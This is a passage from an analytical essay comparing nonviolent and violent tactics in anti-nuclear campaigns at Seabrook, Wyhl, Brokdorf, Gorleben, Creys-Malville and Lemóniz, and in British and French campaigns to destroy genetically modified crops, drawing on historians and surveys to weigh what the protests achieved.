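Opponents of the Seabrook plant tried to occupy its construction site under two different rules. The Clamshell Alliance forbade any damage to property in 1977, while a breakaway group, the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, set out to cut the fence in 1979 and 1980. Both groups faced the same utility, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, and recruited from the same pool of activists, so Seabrook comes closer to a controlled comparison than anything else in the four movements. It is still far from an experiment, because New Hampshire elected a new governor and a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down between the two efforts.

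### The Clamshell system

The townspeople of Seabrook voted against the plant in 1976, according to Narco News, but the company and the state went ahead with it. That July, opponents from across New England formed the Alliance, partly inspired by the occupation at Wyhl. Police arrested 18 members on the site on 1 August and 180 three weeks later.

Organisers prepared much more thoroughly for the third occupation, on 30 April 1977. *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey, 1986), which draws on fieldwork at the Alliance's meetings, reports that the compulsory training took five to seven hours. Trainees acted out encounters with the police and practised coping with fear. Each affinity group had a medic, a press contact, someone to watch for disrupters, and a "spoke" who took the group's view to a central body. The groups decided by consensus, so one person with a serious objection could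 stop a proposal. According to the Clamshell Alliance, organisers also gave their plans in advance to the police, the National Guard and the company.

The occupiers' handbook had nine rules that nobody could change during the action. Fifth Estate's *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action?* (1977), a hostile article in a radical newspaper, quotes seven of them. These banned property damage, running, movement after dark, drugs and alcohol, and breaking through police lines, and required people to sit down in a confrontation.

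About 2,000 people walked onto the site. A reporter for The Harvard Crimson saw state troopers smile as they threw back stray frisbees. The next day police arrested 1,415 occupiers and carried them to buses. Most refused to pay bail, and the state held them in National Guard armories, where they ran workshops on nuclear power and put on talent shows, one judged by guardsmen. After two weeks the governor, Meldrim Thomson, gave in and released the remaining prisoners on favourable terms. Over the following year, activists around the country formed about three dozen similar groups.

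The Nation's *High Tension in the Energy Debate* (1977) credited the marchers' numbers and discipline, but also the "ill-considered response" of the state's highest officials. If Thomson had released everyone the same evening, the story might have lasted a day. The case fits Hess and Martin's suggestion that legal repression can backfire when an organised movement is ready to exploit it. It also shows how much a disciplined campaign may depend on its opponent's mistakes.

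### The legal rally of 1978

By May 1978 more than 5,000 people had trained for a fourth occupation. As an alternative to arrests, Thomas Rath, the state attorney general, offered the Alliance part of the site for a legal rally, provided everyone left afterwards.

Rath announced the offer to the press first. State police had been spying on the Alliance, so he knew that its members were arguing about whether to cut fences. According to Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*, a memoir by a member of its Coordinating Committee, officials told the media about the argument and stirred up fears of "terrorists" from out of state. The committee turned the offer down at first. But some of the local landowners who had promised the occupiers places to camp had received threats, and all but one of the landowners withdrew their land. The committee then accepted the offer without consulting local groups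 in the usual way.

Nobody in the Alliance had yet cut a fence at an occupation, but the possibility that some members might was enough to frighten its closest supporters. This looks like a negative radical flank effect. The Alliance had also been called "terrorist" despite holding three peaceful occupations.

Between 18,000 and 20,000 people came to the rally, roughly ten times as many as had occupied the site in 1977. They included many local residents who, according to NH Radical History, would never have come to an act of civil disobedience. But the rally did not delay construction, and members who had spent months preparing to go to jail felt betrayed.

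Both sides of the fence-cutting dispute quoted the same sentence from the Alliance's founding statement. It committed the Alliance to nonviolent action and allowed site occupations and "other means which put life before property". Militants argued that cutting the fence was allowed because a fence was property and a reactor endangered life. Their opponents cited the commitment to nonviolent action. Some of them thought cutting a fence was violent, and others thought it would damage the Alliance's credibility. The handbook for the 1977 occupation had banned property damage, but only for that occupation. The Alliance had never settled what its permanent commitment to nonviolence meant, and because it made decisions by consensus, neither side could get its interpretation adopted over the other's objections.

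### What local residents thought

Katz and Hunt surveyed local residents by telephone just after this rally. Most thought the protest was peaceful and the grievance legitimate. The survey also found that 58.3% thought the Alliance's recent actions had helped its cause, while 17.4% thought they had hurt it. About 77% rejected the statement that the Alliance had no respect for the law, even though police had arrested its members some 1,600 times in two years.

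Respondents were less sure that the protests had changed minds. About 42% agreed that the Alliance's actions had made local people more opposed to the plant, and 26% disagreed. These answers were guesses about their neighbours' opinions, and there was no earlier survey to check them against.

The sample was also small, giving the 58.3% figure a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and a third of the households refused to take part. Apart from Seabrook itself, the towns that Katz and Hunt list are all in Massachusetts, where residents could not vote for New Hampshire's governor. Above all, the survey followed a legal, state-approved rally. It gives good reason to think that this peaceful event did the Alliance no harm locally, but it provides little evidence about the effects of trespassing.

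### The Coalition at the fence

In January 1979 an Alliance congress considered 55 proposals and passed none. In March, after a weekend of nearly continuous meetings, another congress agreed that a 90% vote could settle a question when consensus failed. In June the militants proposed an occupation in which people would cut the fence and wear helmets and gas masks. Others replied that cutting fences was violent and that the protective clothing would provoke the police. Neither side had the votes to settle it, so the Alliance agreed to endorse the occupation if a separate organisation, the Coalition, ran it. The Coalition made decisions by a 75% majority.

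The Coalition still considered itself nonviolent and did not plan to fight the police, but its members meant to resist removal and avoid arrest. The 1977 occupiers had waited for the police to carry them away. Because the Coalition changed several rules at once, a comparison with the 1977 occupation cannot isolate the effect of cutting the fence.

About 3,000 people tried to enter the site over a weekend in October 1979. Some 400 police drove them back with tear gas, water cannon and clubs. A participant writing in The Harvard Crimson describes officers spraying Mace into people's eyes from inches away and clubbing a seated protester until his hand broke. Downey reports that the police made no arrests, while the participant mentions some, but there were far fewer than in 1977. In May 1980 about 900 officers easily repelled 1,800 people, and the Coalition never occupied the site.

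Something other than fence-cutting may explain the rougher treatment. In 1977, according to Fifth Estate, lawyers for the Alliance and the company had agreed to limit a court injunction to the fenced core of the site, so the occupiers could sit down outside it without breaking through anything. By 1979 the fences protected expensive equipment and two partly built reactors, and the police might have used force against anyone who tried to enter.

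The change of governor is a less likely explanation, because Thomson was a right-wing hardliner and his successor, Hugh Gallen, was a centrist Democrat. In early 1979 police arrested 183 Alliance members who tried to block the delivery of a reactor vessel. During the 1980s protesters climbed over the fence on ladders instead of cutting it, and police again made mass arrests, including more than 1,000 in June 1989. Throughout, the authorities mostly arrested people who were willing to be arrested, and used force against people who tried to break in and avoid arrest. This pattern is the best evidence from Seabrook that the protesters' choice of rule affected state repression.

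The effect on public legitimacy is harder to judge. NH Radical History reports that this time people viewed the state more favorably than the demonstrators, but it cites no poll, and its writer had served on the Alliance's nonviolence training committee. The participant in October 1979 had the opposite impression. Protesters watching television in the camp thought the press had sided with them, perhaps because several reporters were among the victims. The Coalition may have won some sympathy when police beat people who did not hit back, even though it had given up part of the Alliance's discipline.

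The Coalition also drew more people than the Alliance it had left. The Alliance's rally in June 1979 drew only several hundred and left it deeply in debt. Four months later the Coalition brought 3,000 people to the fence, though neither group came close to the crowd of June 1978. Committed activists, then, found the promise of stronger action more attractive than another peaceful rally. But after October, many first-time participants wanted to return to civil disobedience, and attendance fell by 40% the following spring.

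### Was the 1977 occupation a media event?

Militants had attacked the Alliance's rules long before the split. In the Fifth Estate article, Rudy Perkins called the 1977 occupation "a media event, an appeal to ruling class sympathies". Perkins and his friends had wanted to admit anyone who turned up, trained or not, and walked out when the coordinating committee overruled them. He complained that trainees rehearsed handing fence-cutters over to the police, and that organisers had planned to sit outside the main gate if they found the whole site fenced. Harvey Wasserman, the Alliance's national spokesman, confirmed when asked at a public meeting that it had excluded groups and cooperated with the police.

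Perkins was right that the occupation depended on police permission and on publicity. It lasted a weekend and did not physically stop the plant. But many occupiers wanted publicity. In Science for the People's *Fighting Nukes at Seabrook*, participants said they had chosen to sit on the construction site because the press and public could not misinterpret that action.

The Coalition promised to stop the plant directly, but its members never got near the reactors, and it ended up relying on publicity as well. According to the Crimson's participant, one of the happiest moments of the October weekend came when a group returned to camp with 30 feet of fence.

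A more serious criticism is that the required training and meetings kept people out. Midnight Notes' *Strange Victories* (1979), a Marxist analysis of the movement, objected that organisers of an occupation at Shoreham, New York, still insisted on nonviolence training in June 1979, when public alarm about nuclear power was at its height. It argued that a movement of educated people from rural and suburban areas had developed "a fear of uninvited guests" that would hold it back in the cities. A pledge can reassure cautious recruits, as the theory of nonviolent action predicts, but a compulsory day of training is harder for people with jobs and children to attend.

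### Why the Alliance declined

The historian Barbara Epstein took part in the movement she wrote a book about. According to the book's publisher, the University of California Press, she went to jail with about a thousand others for blocking the road to a nuclear weapons laboratory. In a later essay in Monthly Review, she explains that activists adopted nonviolence and consensus to avoid the fate of the movement against the Vietnam War, in which fantasies of violence among activists had frightened many people out of politics.

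Epstein gives three main reasons why such groups declined: they could not move beyond mass civil disobedience, they clung to consensus, and they would not admit that they had leaders. She argues that in each campaign, the protests stopped growing once everyone willing to be arrested over the issue had joined, and it then became clear that arrests alone would not defeat the industry.

The Alliance had not clearly reached that limit. The number arrested had risen from 18 to 180 to 1,415, and more than three times as many had trained for the 1978 occupation by the time the committee called it off. Nobody knows how many would have gone through with it, or whether the state could have coped. *The Grapes of Rath*, written by a committee member, nevertheless agrees with Epstein that the Alliance was fixated on ever larger occupations. It argues that members wanted to repeat the excitement of 1977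 and neglected the slower work of keeping local people on their side.

Epstein's criticism of consensus fits the Alliance better. An Alliance-wide decision took at least two months, because each new proposal had to go back to the local groups, and the state's offer had a deadline. Ryan (2009) argues in *Blocking progress* that consensus is undemocratic in principle because it turns majority rule into minority rule. Al Giordano, who was arrested at Seabrook as a teenager, recalls in Clamshell Alliance's *Thirty Years After* that he helped block a fence-cutting proposal and then gave way after hours of argument. Looking back, he blames the endless meetings and the outsiders, himself included, who felt entitled to overrule the people of the New Hampshire coast. He doesn't think fence-cutting or the legal rally was the real problem.

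Downey disagrees with explanations that treat consensus as a simple mistake. Members wanted to stop the plant, but also to run their organisation without anyone dominating anyone else. A quick vote would have served the first aim at the expense of the second. Nonviolence also served both aims, so giving it up would have fundamentally changed the group.

These accounts suggest that the nonviolence pledge alone did not destroy the Alliance. In 1977 organisers turned away people who rejected the rules, and the occupation went ahead without them. By 1979 the Alliance could neither enforce its old rule nor adopt a new one. With majority voting, it might have lost a militant minority in a month instead of arguing for a year. The delay hurt the Alliance because the movement's best opportunity came during it.

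### One reactor cancelled, one running

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Federal regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, and later required workable evacuation plans before a new plant could run. Evacuation was a particular problem at Seabrook, which is close to beaches that fill with visitors in summer. Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, refused to submit plans for the towns on his side of the border, and doubts about evacuation held up the licence for years. The plant received its licence soon after George H. W. Bush defeated Dukakis in the 1988 presidential election.

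By then the owners had cancelled the second reactor, and the company had gone bankrupt. Neither event came soon after an occupation, since there was little mass protest at Seabrook for most of the 1980s. The company's finances are a better explanation. The company had wanted to charge customers for the plant during construction, but Gallen won the governorship in 1978 largely by opposing these charges, and then signed a law banning them. The company therefore had no income from the plant while construction grew more expensive, and every delay added interest.

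The Alliance contributed to this, because its members campaigned against the charges as well as occupying the site. Opponents of the planned plant at Montague, Massachusetts, had also campaigned on electricity prices, and Narco News credits that campaign with forcing the company to cancel the plant. The occupations may have helped by making Seabrook a well-known controversy before the election. But people could have voted for Gallen just to keep their electricity bills down, and nobody has measured how many had the protests in mind.

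The protests and the reactor cancellations may also have had a common cause. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* argues that the movement grew out of the industry's decline. Changes in financial and energy markets threatened nuclear power in the early 1970s. Its supporters in business and government then defended it so openly that opponents had a visible target, most of all at Seabrook. If this is right, some of the reactors that protesters took credit for stopping would have been cancelled anyway. American utilities had almost stopped ordering new reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island.

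Tom Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the movement more credit. In the Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017), he argues that it was a major reason the United States never built the 1,000 reactors political leaders had promised, and that the Alliance made nuclear power a national concern. His view deserves some weight because he works for the agency that regulates the industry. The groups that formed after the 1977 occupation were already active when the accident happened, so they could immediately use it to oppose plants near them. But the accident would have alarmed voters and investors without them, and it did far more than any occupation to make the protesters' warnings believable.

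## Anti-nuclear campaigns in West Germany, France and Spain

Opponents of nuclear power in Western Europe used methods from sit-down blockades to murder, a much wider range than at Seabrook, where the argument over tactics was about a fence. The West German, French and Spanish governments planned rapid nuclear expansion after the 1973 oil crisis, and protests soon centred on particular sites.

| Site | Main forms of opposition | Result |
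|---|---|---|
| Wyhl, West Germany | Largely peaceful occupation, lawsuits | Never built |
| Brokdorf, West Germany | Mass protest with violent clashes, lawsuits | Opened in 1986 |
| Gorleben, West Germany | Mostly nonviolent protest over four decades | Reprocessing plant dropped in 1979, waste repository in 2020 |
| Wackersdorf, West Germany | Mass protest with violent clashes, lawsuits | Abandoned in 1989 |
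| Creys-Malville, France | Mass protest with violent clashes | Began supplying power in 1986 |
| Plogoff, France | Local resistance, including stone-throwing | Cancelled in 1981 |
| Lemóniz, Spain | Mass protest, armed attacks by ETA | Nearly finished, never ran |

Protesters fought the police at projects that went ahead and at some that did not, and most of the campaigns mixed several tactics, so the outcomes alone do not show whether violence worked.

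### Wyhl and Brokdorf

In February 1975 a few hundred people occupied the building site for a nuclear plant at Wyhl, in south-west Germany. Police cleared them out, but several thousand came back a few days later. In March a court in Freiburg suspended the work because it doubted that a delay would cause a power shortage. According to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, the protesters stayed for most of the year, until they, the contractor and the state government informally agreed to a moratorium. The utility won the legal fight ten years later, but by then demand for electricity had grown more slowly than forecast and the state premier had shelved the plant. The occupation probably helped mainly by delaying construction.

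The dispute at Wyhl stayed regional, and the parties kept nuclear power out of the 1976 federal election. Soon afterwards the authorities licensed a reactor at Brokdorf, on the lower Elbe, but announced the licence only after the company had moved in equipment overnight. Two weeks later about 10,000 demonstrators arrived. Large groups broke through the police barriers, and demonstrators and police fought a battle that Kolb likens to a civil war. The battle put nuclear power at the top of the national news. Regional branches of the two governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, began to turn against nuclear power.

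In 1977 the West German federal government changed its aim from as much nuclear power as possible to as much as necessary, and the authorities issued no construction licences for nuclear plants between July 1977 and July 1982. The policy change and the halt in licensing are the best evidence from West Germany that violent confrontation helped. Kolb argues that disruption brought concessions because the governing parties were divided and feared losing votes to the new Green lists.

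Kolb treats the disruption of 1975 to 1977 as a single wave, so the account cannot separate the fighting at Brokdorf from the mostly peaceful occupation at Wyhl. One concession, a stricter safety clause in the nuclear law, passed in August 1976, before the fighting at Brokdorf began. The violence split the movement into factions, although the movement kept its mass following. The Brokdorf reactor opened in October 1986 and ran until the end of 2021.

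### Lawsuits and the Brokdorf ruling

Lawsuits may have hurt the West German nuclear programme more than protests at the construction sites did. A legal challenge to a permit stopped construction unless the licensing authority declared that the public interest required work to continue. In 1977 courts halted work at four plants, including Brokdorf, where the judges asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians contradicted one another.

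Few of these victories lasted. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, pointed out that no appeal court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a nuclear licence. The later exception was the Mülheim-Kärlich plant on the Rhine, which ran only briefly before the courts annulled its construction permit. But delays did raise costs. Kolb cites an estimate that, without court orders and changing safety rules, German nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7. While the cases dragged on, forecasts of electricity demand fell, and the utilities cancelled plants they no longer needed.

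The lawsuits and the protests were linked. Judges rejected every challenge while the main parties agreed on nuclear power, and began to disagree with one another only after 1975, when the political consensus broke down. The fighting at Brokdorf may therefore have helped the lawsuits, if it helped to divide the politicians.

The most important German court ruling on the right to protest is also named after Brokdorf. Before a demonstration planned for 28 February 1981, the district administrator banned all protest about the reactor in a large area around the site. Tens of thousands marched anyway, most of them peacefully, though a minority fought the police. Organisers had challenged the ban, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on their complaint in May 1985.

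The German constitution guarantees the right to assemble "peacefully and without weapons". The court held that peaceful marchers keep this right even if other people in the crowd riot. The authorities must normally act against the violent minority. They may ban a whole demonstration in advance only after trying milder measures, and only if it is highly probable that the organisers and their followers intend violence or at least approve of it. The court upheld the complaint against the wider ban.

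The court also said that the authorities need stronger grounds to intervene when organisers cooperate with them and take steps to keep the protest peaceful. A commitment to nonviolence therefore has some legal value in Germany as evidence of the organisers' intentions. Under the ruling, if organisers keep that commitment, their followers do not lose their rights when outsiders throw stones.

### Gorleben and Wackersdorf

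In 1977 the state of Lower Saxony chose Gorleben, a village near the East German border, for a plant to reprocess spent nuclear fuel and a repository for the waste. Opposition peaked in March 1979, when farmers drove tractors to Hanover, the state capital. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin wrote in Resources that more than 50,000 people demonstrated. The state premier, Ernst Albrecht, then said that his government could not build the reprocessing plant against such massive opposition.

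Nelkin considered the demonstration decisive, but it took place only days after the accident at Three Mile Island, and no one can tell how much Albrecht would have conceded without the accident. West German courts had also made new reactors depend on a solution for their waste, so by blocking one plant at Gorleben, protesters could hold up reactors across the country.

The plan for a repository at Gorleben survived, and the campaign against it continued. In 1980 protesters occupied a drilling site for a month, and most sat still while the police carried them away. Between 1995 and 2011 thousands of people repeatedly blocked trains and lorries bringing nuclear waste to a storage site at Gorleben. Most sat on the tracks or the road, though saboteurs sometimes damaged railway lines. In November 2004 one of these trains killed Sébastien Briat, a 21-year-old French protester, in Lorraine.

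In 2020 the federal company searching for a repository site ruled out Gorleben on geological grounds. Protest was not part of the official reason, but parliament had restarted the search in 2013 largely because the conflict over Gorleben had made the old plan hard to carry out. Of these sites, Gorleben is the clearest case of a mostly nonviolent campaign that lasted long enough to benefit when the politics changed.

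After Albrecht's decision, the industry moved the planned reprocessing plant to Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where the state premier, Franz Josef Strauss, welcomed it. Construction began in December 1985. Many local people supported the protests, including the head of the district administration, who refused to approve the project. At Easter and Whitsun 1986, militants fought police at the fence, and police fired CS gas into crowds that included families.

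Two protesters died that spring. Erna Sielka had a heart attack during a demonstration, and Alois Sonnleitner died of an asthma attack after police used the gas. In September a police helicopter collided with a train near the site, and an officer, Johann Hirschinger, later died of his injuries.

The utilities abandoned the Wackersdorf plant in 1989, after arranging to have their fuel reprocessed more cheaply at La Hague in France. Strauss, the plant's most powerful supporter, had died the year before. Protest and lawsuits had raised the cost and delayed the work, but militants and peaceful opponents had both taken part, so the decision cannot be credited to either group. As with the move from Gorleben, the victory partly just moved reprocessing elsewhere, since German fuel continued to go to La Hague until 2005.

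### Creys-Malville and Plogoff

French opponents mobilised earlier than the Germans and in similar numbers. In July 1976, about 20,000 people joined the first big demonstration against Superphénix, a fast-breeder reactor planned at Creys-Malville near Lyon. Kolb puts the crowd a year later at 40,000 to 60,000.

The authorities had banned the second march, and some demonstrators came ready to fight. On 31 July 1977 a police grenade killed Vital Michalon, a 31-year-old teacher. Grenades also maimed two other protesters and a police officer. The prefect blamed visitors from West Germany and compared their arrival to the wartime occupation.

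After the killing, the movement lost much of its credibility and never fully recovered, while the authorities apparently escaped a backlash, perhaps because the violence in the crowd made it easier for officials to blame the victims. But nonviolent discipline might not have saved the campaign. Kolb mainly blames France's politicians for its failure. The Socialists disagreed among themselves about nuclear power, but the parties turned the issue into a familiar argument over who should own the industry and profit from it. Anti-nuclear candidates never threatened those parties at the polls.

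More destructive tactics against the Superphénix reactor did no better. In January 1982 attackers fired rockets at the unfinished reactor, hurting nobody and causing little damage. It began supplying power four years later. It performed badly and cost a great deal, and a government that included the Greens closed it in the late 1990s.

Plogoff, in Brittany, was a partial exception. In 1980 residents threw stones at riot police during the public inquiry into a planned power station. François Mitterrand won the presidency the next year, and the new Socialist government cancelled the project. Kolb attributes the cancellation to persistent, deeply rooted local resistance, but notes that the national programme shrank only slightly, and that it did so because France expected excess generating capacity.

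### Lemóniz: what ETA's killings achieved

The utility Iberduero began building two reactors at Lemóniz, near Bilbao, in 1972, while Franco ruled Spain. *El abrazo del oso* (López Romo, 2025) traces how an environmental campaign there became entangled with ETA, an armed group fighting for an independent Basque state. As late as 1960, ETA had suggested that nuclear power might make the Basque Country self-sufficient in energy.

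The early campaign was peaceful and very large. In May 1976 neighbourhood and family associations formed a commission to defend a "non-nuclear Basque coast". According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories, the commission had gathered 150,000 signatures by July. Newspapers reported more than 30,000 people at a march that August and 150,000 in Bilbao in July 1977, although López Romo thinks the press probably inflated its figures. Some households refused to pay their electricity bills.

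ETA's bombing campaign began in June 1977. A bomb at the plant killed two workers, Alberto Negro and Andrés Guerra, on 17 March 1978, and another killed Ángel Baños on 13 June 1979. ETA kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, and killed him on 6 February 1981. On 5 May 1982 it shot dead Ryan's successor, Ángel Pascual, in front of Pascual's son, who was wounded in the hand. López Romo counts 246 attacks, most of them on substations and pylons, with 14 people injured as well as the five killed. Four ETA members also died in the campaign, three of them when their own bombs exploded.

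A civil guard also killed a protester, 23-year-old Gladys del Estal, on 3 June 1979. He shot her in the back of the neck at an authorised demonstration in Tudela, where she had joined a peaceful sit-in. A court sentenced him to 18 months for reckless negligence.

Some people on both sides of the argument over violence believed that ETA had stopped the Lemóniz plant. Iñaki Gil de San Vicente, a radical nationalist in the anti-nuclear committees, called the outcome an unequivocal success. José Ramón Recalde, a lawyer who distanced himself from the movement after Ryan's murder, agreed that ETA had closed the plant but refused to judge a killing by its consequences.

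The order of events supports them. Work stopped after Ryan's murder, when employees stayed away under threat. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* described the plant as practically finished by then. In March 1982 Iberduero and the Spanish and Basque governments agreed that a Basque public company would manage it. ETA killed Pascual on the day the company was formally created. Both governments insisted they would carry on, but the reactors never started.

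Five years of mass protest had not stopped construction at Lemóniz, and it was not clear that the protesters spoke for most Basques. In a 1981 poll, 37% wanted to halt the plant for good, and another 37% would let it run, most of them only under conditions such as Basque public control. The remaining 26% did not know or did not answer, perhaps partly out of fear. The Basque government had proposed a referendum, which could have settled the matter without any killing, but the Spanish government refused. Austria had held a referendum in 1978, when voters decided by 50.5% to 49.5% not to open a completed plant at Zwentendorf.

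The first evidence against ETA's claim is the national moratorium that the Socialists introduced after winning the election of October 1982. They had taken a firmly anti-nuclear position after Three Mile Island. The moratorium stopped work on five reactors, including some at Valdecaballeros in western Spain, far from ETA's campaign. Kolb attributes it to the change of government and to public opinion, which was against new plants by almost 20 points. Spain's utilities were also deeply in debt and had ordered more reactors than they needed.

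Accounts date the end of Lemóniz differently because it came in stages. Work stopped in 1981, the Socialists wrote a moratorium into their energy plan in 1983, the moratorium took effect in 1984, and a 1994 law made the cancellations final. The Global Nonviolent Action Database, which uses the 1983 date, lists ETA's attacks, popular disapproval and weakening government support as joint causes. *Controversia nuclear en España* (Fernández, Cuevas and Vergara, 2021) concludes that ETA's intervention and the transition to democracy reinforced the decision for a moratorium.

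The Socialists who took office in 1982 suspended reactors under construction and let working ones run, so their moratorium stopped Lemóniz only because the plant was still unfinished. Without ETA's murders, at least one of its two reactors might well have been working by the election, and would probably have stayed open. The killings therefore probably did help to stop the plant, by delaying it until a government willing to cancel it took office. The case for crediting ETA with the national moratorium is much weaker. Nonviolent opposition from a local commission and the surrounding councils had already stopped another Basque plant, at Deba, before construction began, when the owners had much less to lose.

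ETA's help harmed the movement. López Romo compares it to a bear hug that suffocated the protests ETA claimed to support. Activists argued about ETA at meetings meant to discuss Lemóniz, and some moderates left. The anti-nuclear organisations never publicly condemned ETA's murders, though some members were appalled. Koldo Unceta, then on a local committee, remembered being paralysed and frightened into silence after Ryan's death.

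Attendance also collapsed. The largest demonstrations drew 100,000 people in March 1978 and 60,000 in April 1979, but no later one drew more than about 10,000. López Romo partly blames the planned murders that began in 1981, but most of the decline had happened by August 1979, after the bombs had killed three workers. Street protest was also declining across Spain as democracy became established, so violence was probably not the only cause.

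López Romo also collected press reports of 84 anti-nuclear demonstrations and found enough detail on 72 to compare slogans with police action. Police broke up 3 of the 29 where nobody chanted support for ETA, and 16 of the 43 where some people did. This suggests that even verbal support for violence increased repression, but the comparison does not account for the possibility that demonstrators who cheered ETA may also have been more likely to throw stones or build barricades. Del Estal's death also shows that behaving peacefully did not guarantee safety.

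### Political systems and party competition

Differences between political systems may explain more of these results than differences in tactics. Kitschelt compared how easily new demands could enter politics in France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States, and how effectively each government could carry out its decisions. In France, opponents had few ways into the political system and little power to obstruct it. West Germany's main parties were also closed to opponents at first, but courts and state governments could delay federal decisions.

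Kitschelt also argued that a closed political system pushes protesters towards confrontation, while an open one encourages them to lobby, sue and stand for election. If so, the French movement's defeat is weak evidence against its tactics.

The German sociologist Dieter Rucht objected to this approach in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, which compared the United States, France and West Germany and concluded that political opportunity structure was too simple a concept to explain why movements differed so much in their members, strategies and methods. Brokdorf and Gorleben support his objection, since West Germans protested in very different ways there under the same constitution. Hilson's *Critiquing Kitschelt* adds that Kitschelt misjudged how much French groups used the courts. They challenged more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981, but almost always lost. The political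 system seems to have affected whether lawsuits worked more than whether anyone tried them.

Kolb's comparison of 18 countries up to the Chernobyl accident of 1986 gives the theory only partial support. Across all 18, the openness of the political system made no significant difference to the movements' success. It did matter when Kolb left out Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where opponents only had to prevent a first reactor. Disagreement among leading politicians was the strongest predictor in both groups, while the strength of the movement alone was not significant. The French movement was one of the strongest but achieved almost nothing, while the weaker Dutch movement did much better.

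Several of these explanations overlap. The countries that never introduced nuclear power, for instance, were also small and had hostile publics and divided politicians. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later study of opinion, protest and Green parties across Western Europe, found that neither a critical public nor large protests were sufficient to change policy. In the book's conclusion, Müller, Thurner and Schulze argue that the mainstream parties came to compete over nuclear power and readily changed position when they might win or lose office.

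None of these comparisons measures how strictly protesters kept to nonviolence, so they cannot show whether stricter nonviolence would have won more often in the same country. They do suggest that protest was most useful when it gave some politicians a reason to break with the others. Both the occupation at Wyhl and the fighting at Brokdorf may have done that.

### Nuclear policy in 2026

Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power came to depend heavily on elections. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed the first phase-out law in 2002. Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, less than two weeks before an election in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl. The Greens still took the premiership there. Germany closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023,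 and its politicians still argue about whether that was a mistake.

France, by contrast, has 57 reactors, which supply around two-thirds of its electricity, and its government plans to build at least six more. Spain still has seven. Under a schedule agreed in 2019, they are to close between 2027 and 2035, but in 2025 the owners of Almaraz, the first plant due to shut, applied to keep it running until 2030.

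## Open and covert destruction of genetically modified crops

Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops in Britain and France wrecked hundreds of field trials but very rarely attacked anyone. At Seabrook, people who had pledged nonviolence argued for years about whether they could cut a fence. Thousands of French activists signed a similar pledge, yet the purpose of their protests was to destroy property. The GM campaigns therefore show what can happen when activists rule out violence against people but allow damage to property. We can also use them to compare open and covert action, because most French activists worked by daylight and accepted arrest, while most British activists came at night and left unseen.

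### Destroying crops by daylight

The British group genetiX snowball began on 4 July 1998, when six people took part in a public action against a crop trial run by Monsanto, an American seed company. Some of its founders had belonged to the peace movement of the 1980s, which tried to build a "snowball" of arrests by having more people break the law each time. Doherty and Hayes's *Having Your Day in Court* describes the group's rules. Members told the farmer and the police they were coming, though not always when. They acted only in daylight, damaged no more than 100 plants each, and were prepared for arrest. They hoped enough people would join to make the government stop all GM planting for five years.

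About 1,000 people pledged to take action, but very few did, and the campaign never grew. Monsanto obtained injunctions against activists who had given their names, and the group spent much of its time in court. When the case reached the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith noted that farmers owned all but one of the company's British trial sites. Activists who wanted to confront a corporation therefore usually had to walk onto a farmer's land. One critic in the movement told Doherty and Hayes that perhaps ten people had worked for over a year to pull up a couple of hundred plants, when they could have pulled up thousands at night. The group took no action after 1999 and disbanded in 2001.

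In July 1999, 28 Greenpeace activists, including the organisation's British executive director, Peter Melchett, cut down part of a GM maize trial at Lyng in Norfolk. They argued in court that they had a lawful excuse because they were preventing a greater harm. After two trials, a jury acquitted them of criminal damage in September 2000. The case received more coverage than any other crop destruction in Britain, but Greenpeace did not repeat the action there. Some of its national branches, particularly in the global South, felt that the action had compromised the organisation's commitment to nonviolence.

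The French campaign was much larger. José Bové and other members of the Confédération paysanne, a left-wing union of small farmers, had been destroying GM crops since 1997. In 2003 the union and several environmental groups launched the Faucheurs volontaires ("voluntary reapers"), and some 7,000 people eventually joined by signing a charter. They promised to act without violence, to keep their faces uncovered, and to take responsibility for what they did. They could use only their hands and feet on the plants.

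When 58 Faucheurs reached a maize trial at Poinville in August 2007, gendarmes were already waiting but said they were too few to stop the action. The activists gave them a list of names. If prosecutors picked out only a few leaders, other participants asked to stand trial too. After police arrested nine people at Menville in 2004, another 222 declared themselves equally responsible. The Faucheurs deliberately had no legal status, so a seed company that won damages could pursue individuals but not bankrupt the farmers' union.

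Bové called the crop destruction "civic" rather than "civil" disobedience, and presented it as the work of responsible citizens who wanted more state regulation. Drawing on an earlier study by Hayes, Doherty and Hayes argue in *Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities* (2012) that the new word also let the campaign avoid the question of whether destroying crops is nonviolent. The European research commissioner condemned the wrecking of a Belgian rapeseed trial as an act of violence (*Destruction of experimental GMO field trials is unacceptable, says Busquin*, Times Higher Education, 2002).

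### Night raids, overpowered guards and arson

Small groups of mostly young anarchists carried out the British night raids. Many had learned sabotage in earlier campaigns against new roads. By the end of 1998 there were reports of damage at 40 small trial sites, and 70 more followed in 1999. Activists also claimed to have damaged or destroyed 91 of the 476 larger farm trials that the government ran until 2003.

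Covert raiders preferred to work at night because they could destroy more plants and were unlikely to be caught. They also called genetiX snowball elitist, since people with mortgages and families could not risk arrest. Neither group planned to hurt anyone, so they disagreed about openness rather than violence. Theorists of nonviolence usually claim that discipline brings in more people, but the raiders may have been right that accepting arrest keeps some people away.

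Covert raiders still cared about public opinion. Those who hit up to nine sites in one night in June 1999 called themselves "Ambridge Against Genetics", after the village in a BBC radio soap opera that was running a story about crop destruction. Other raiders, in Scotland, left large X shapes in the fields and issued a press release written as if from aliens.

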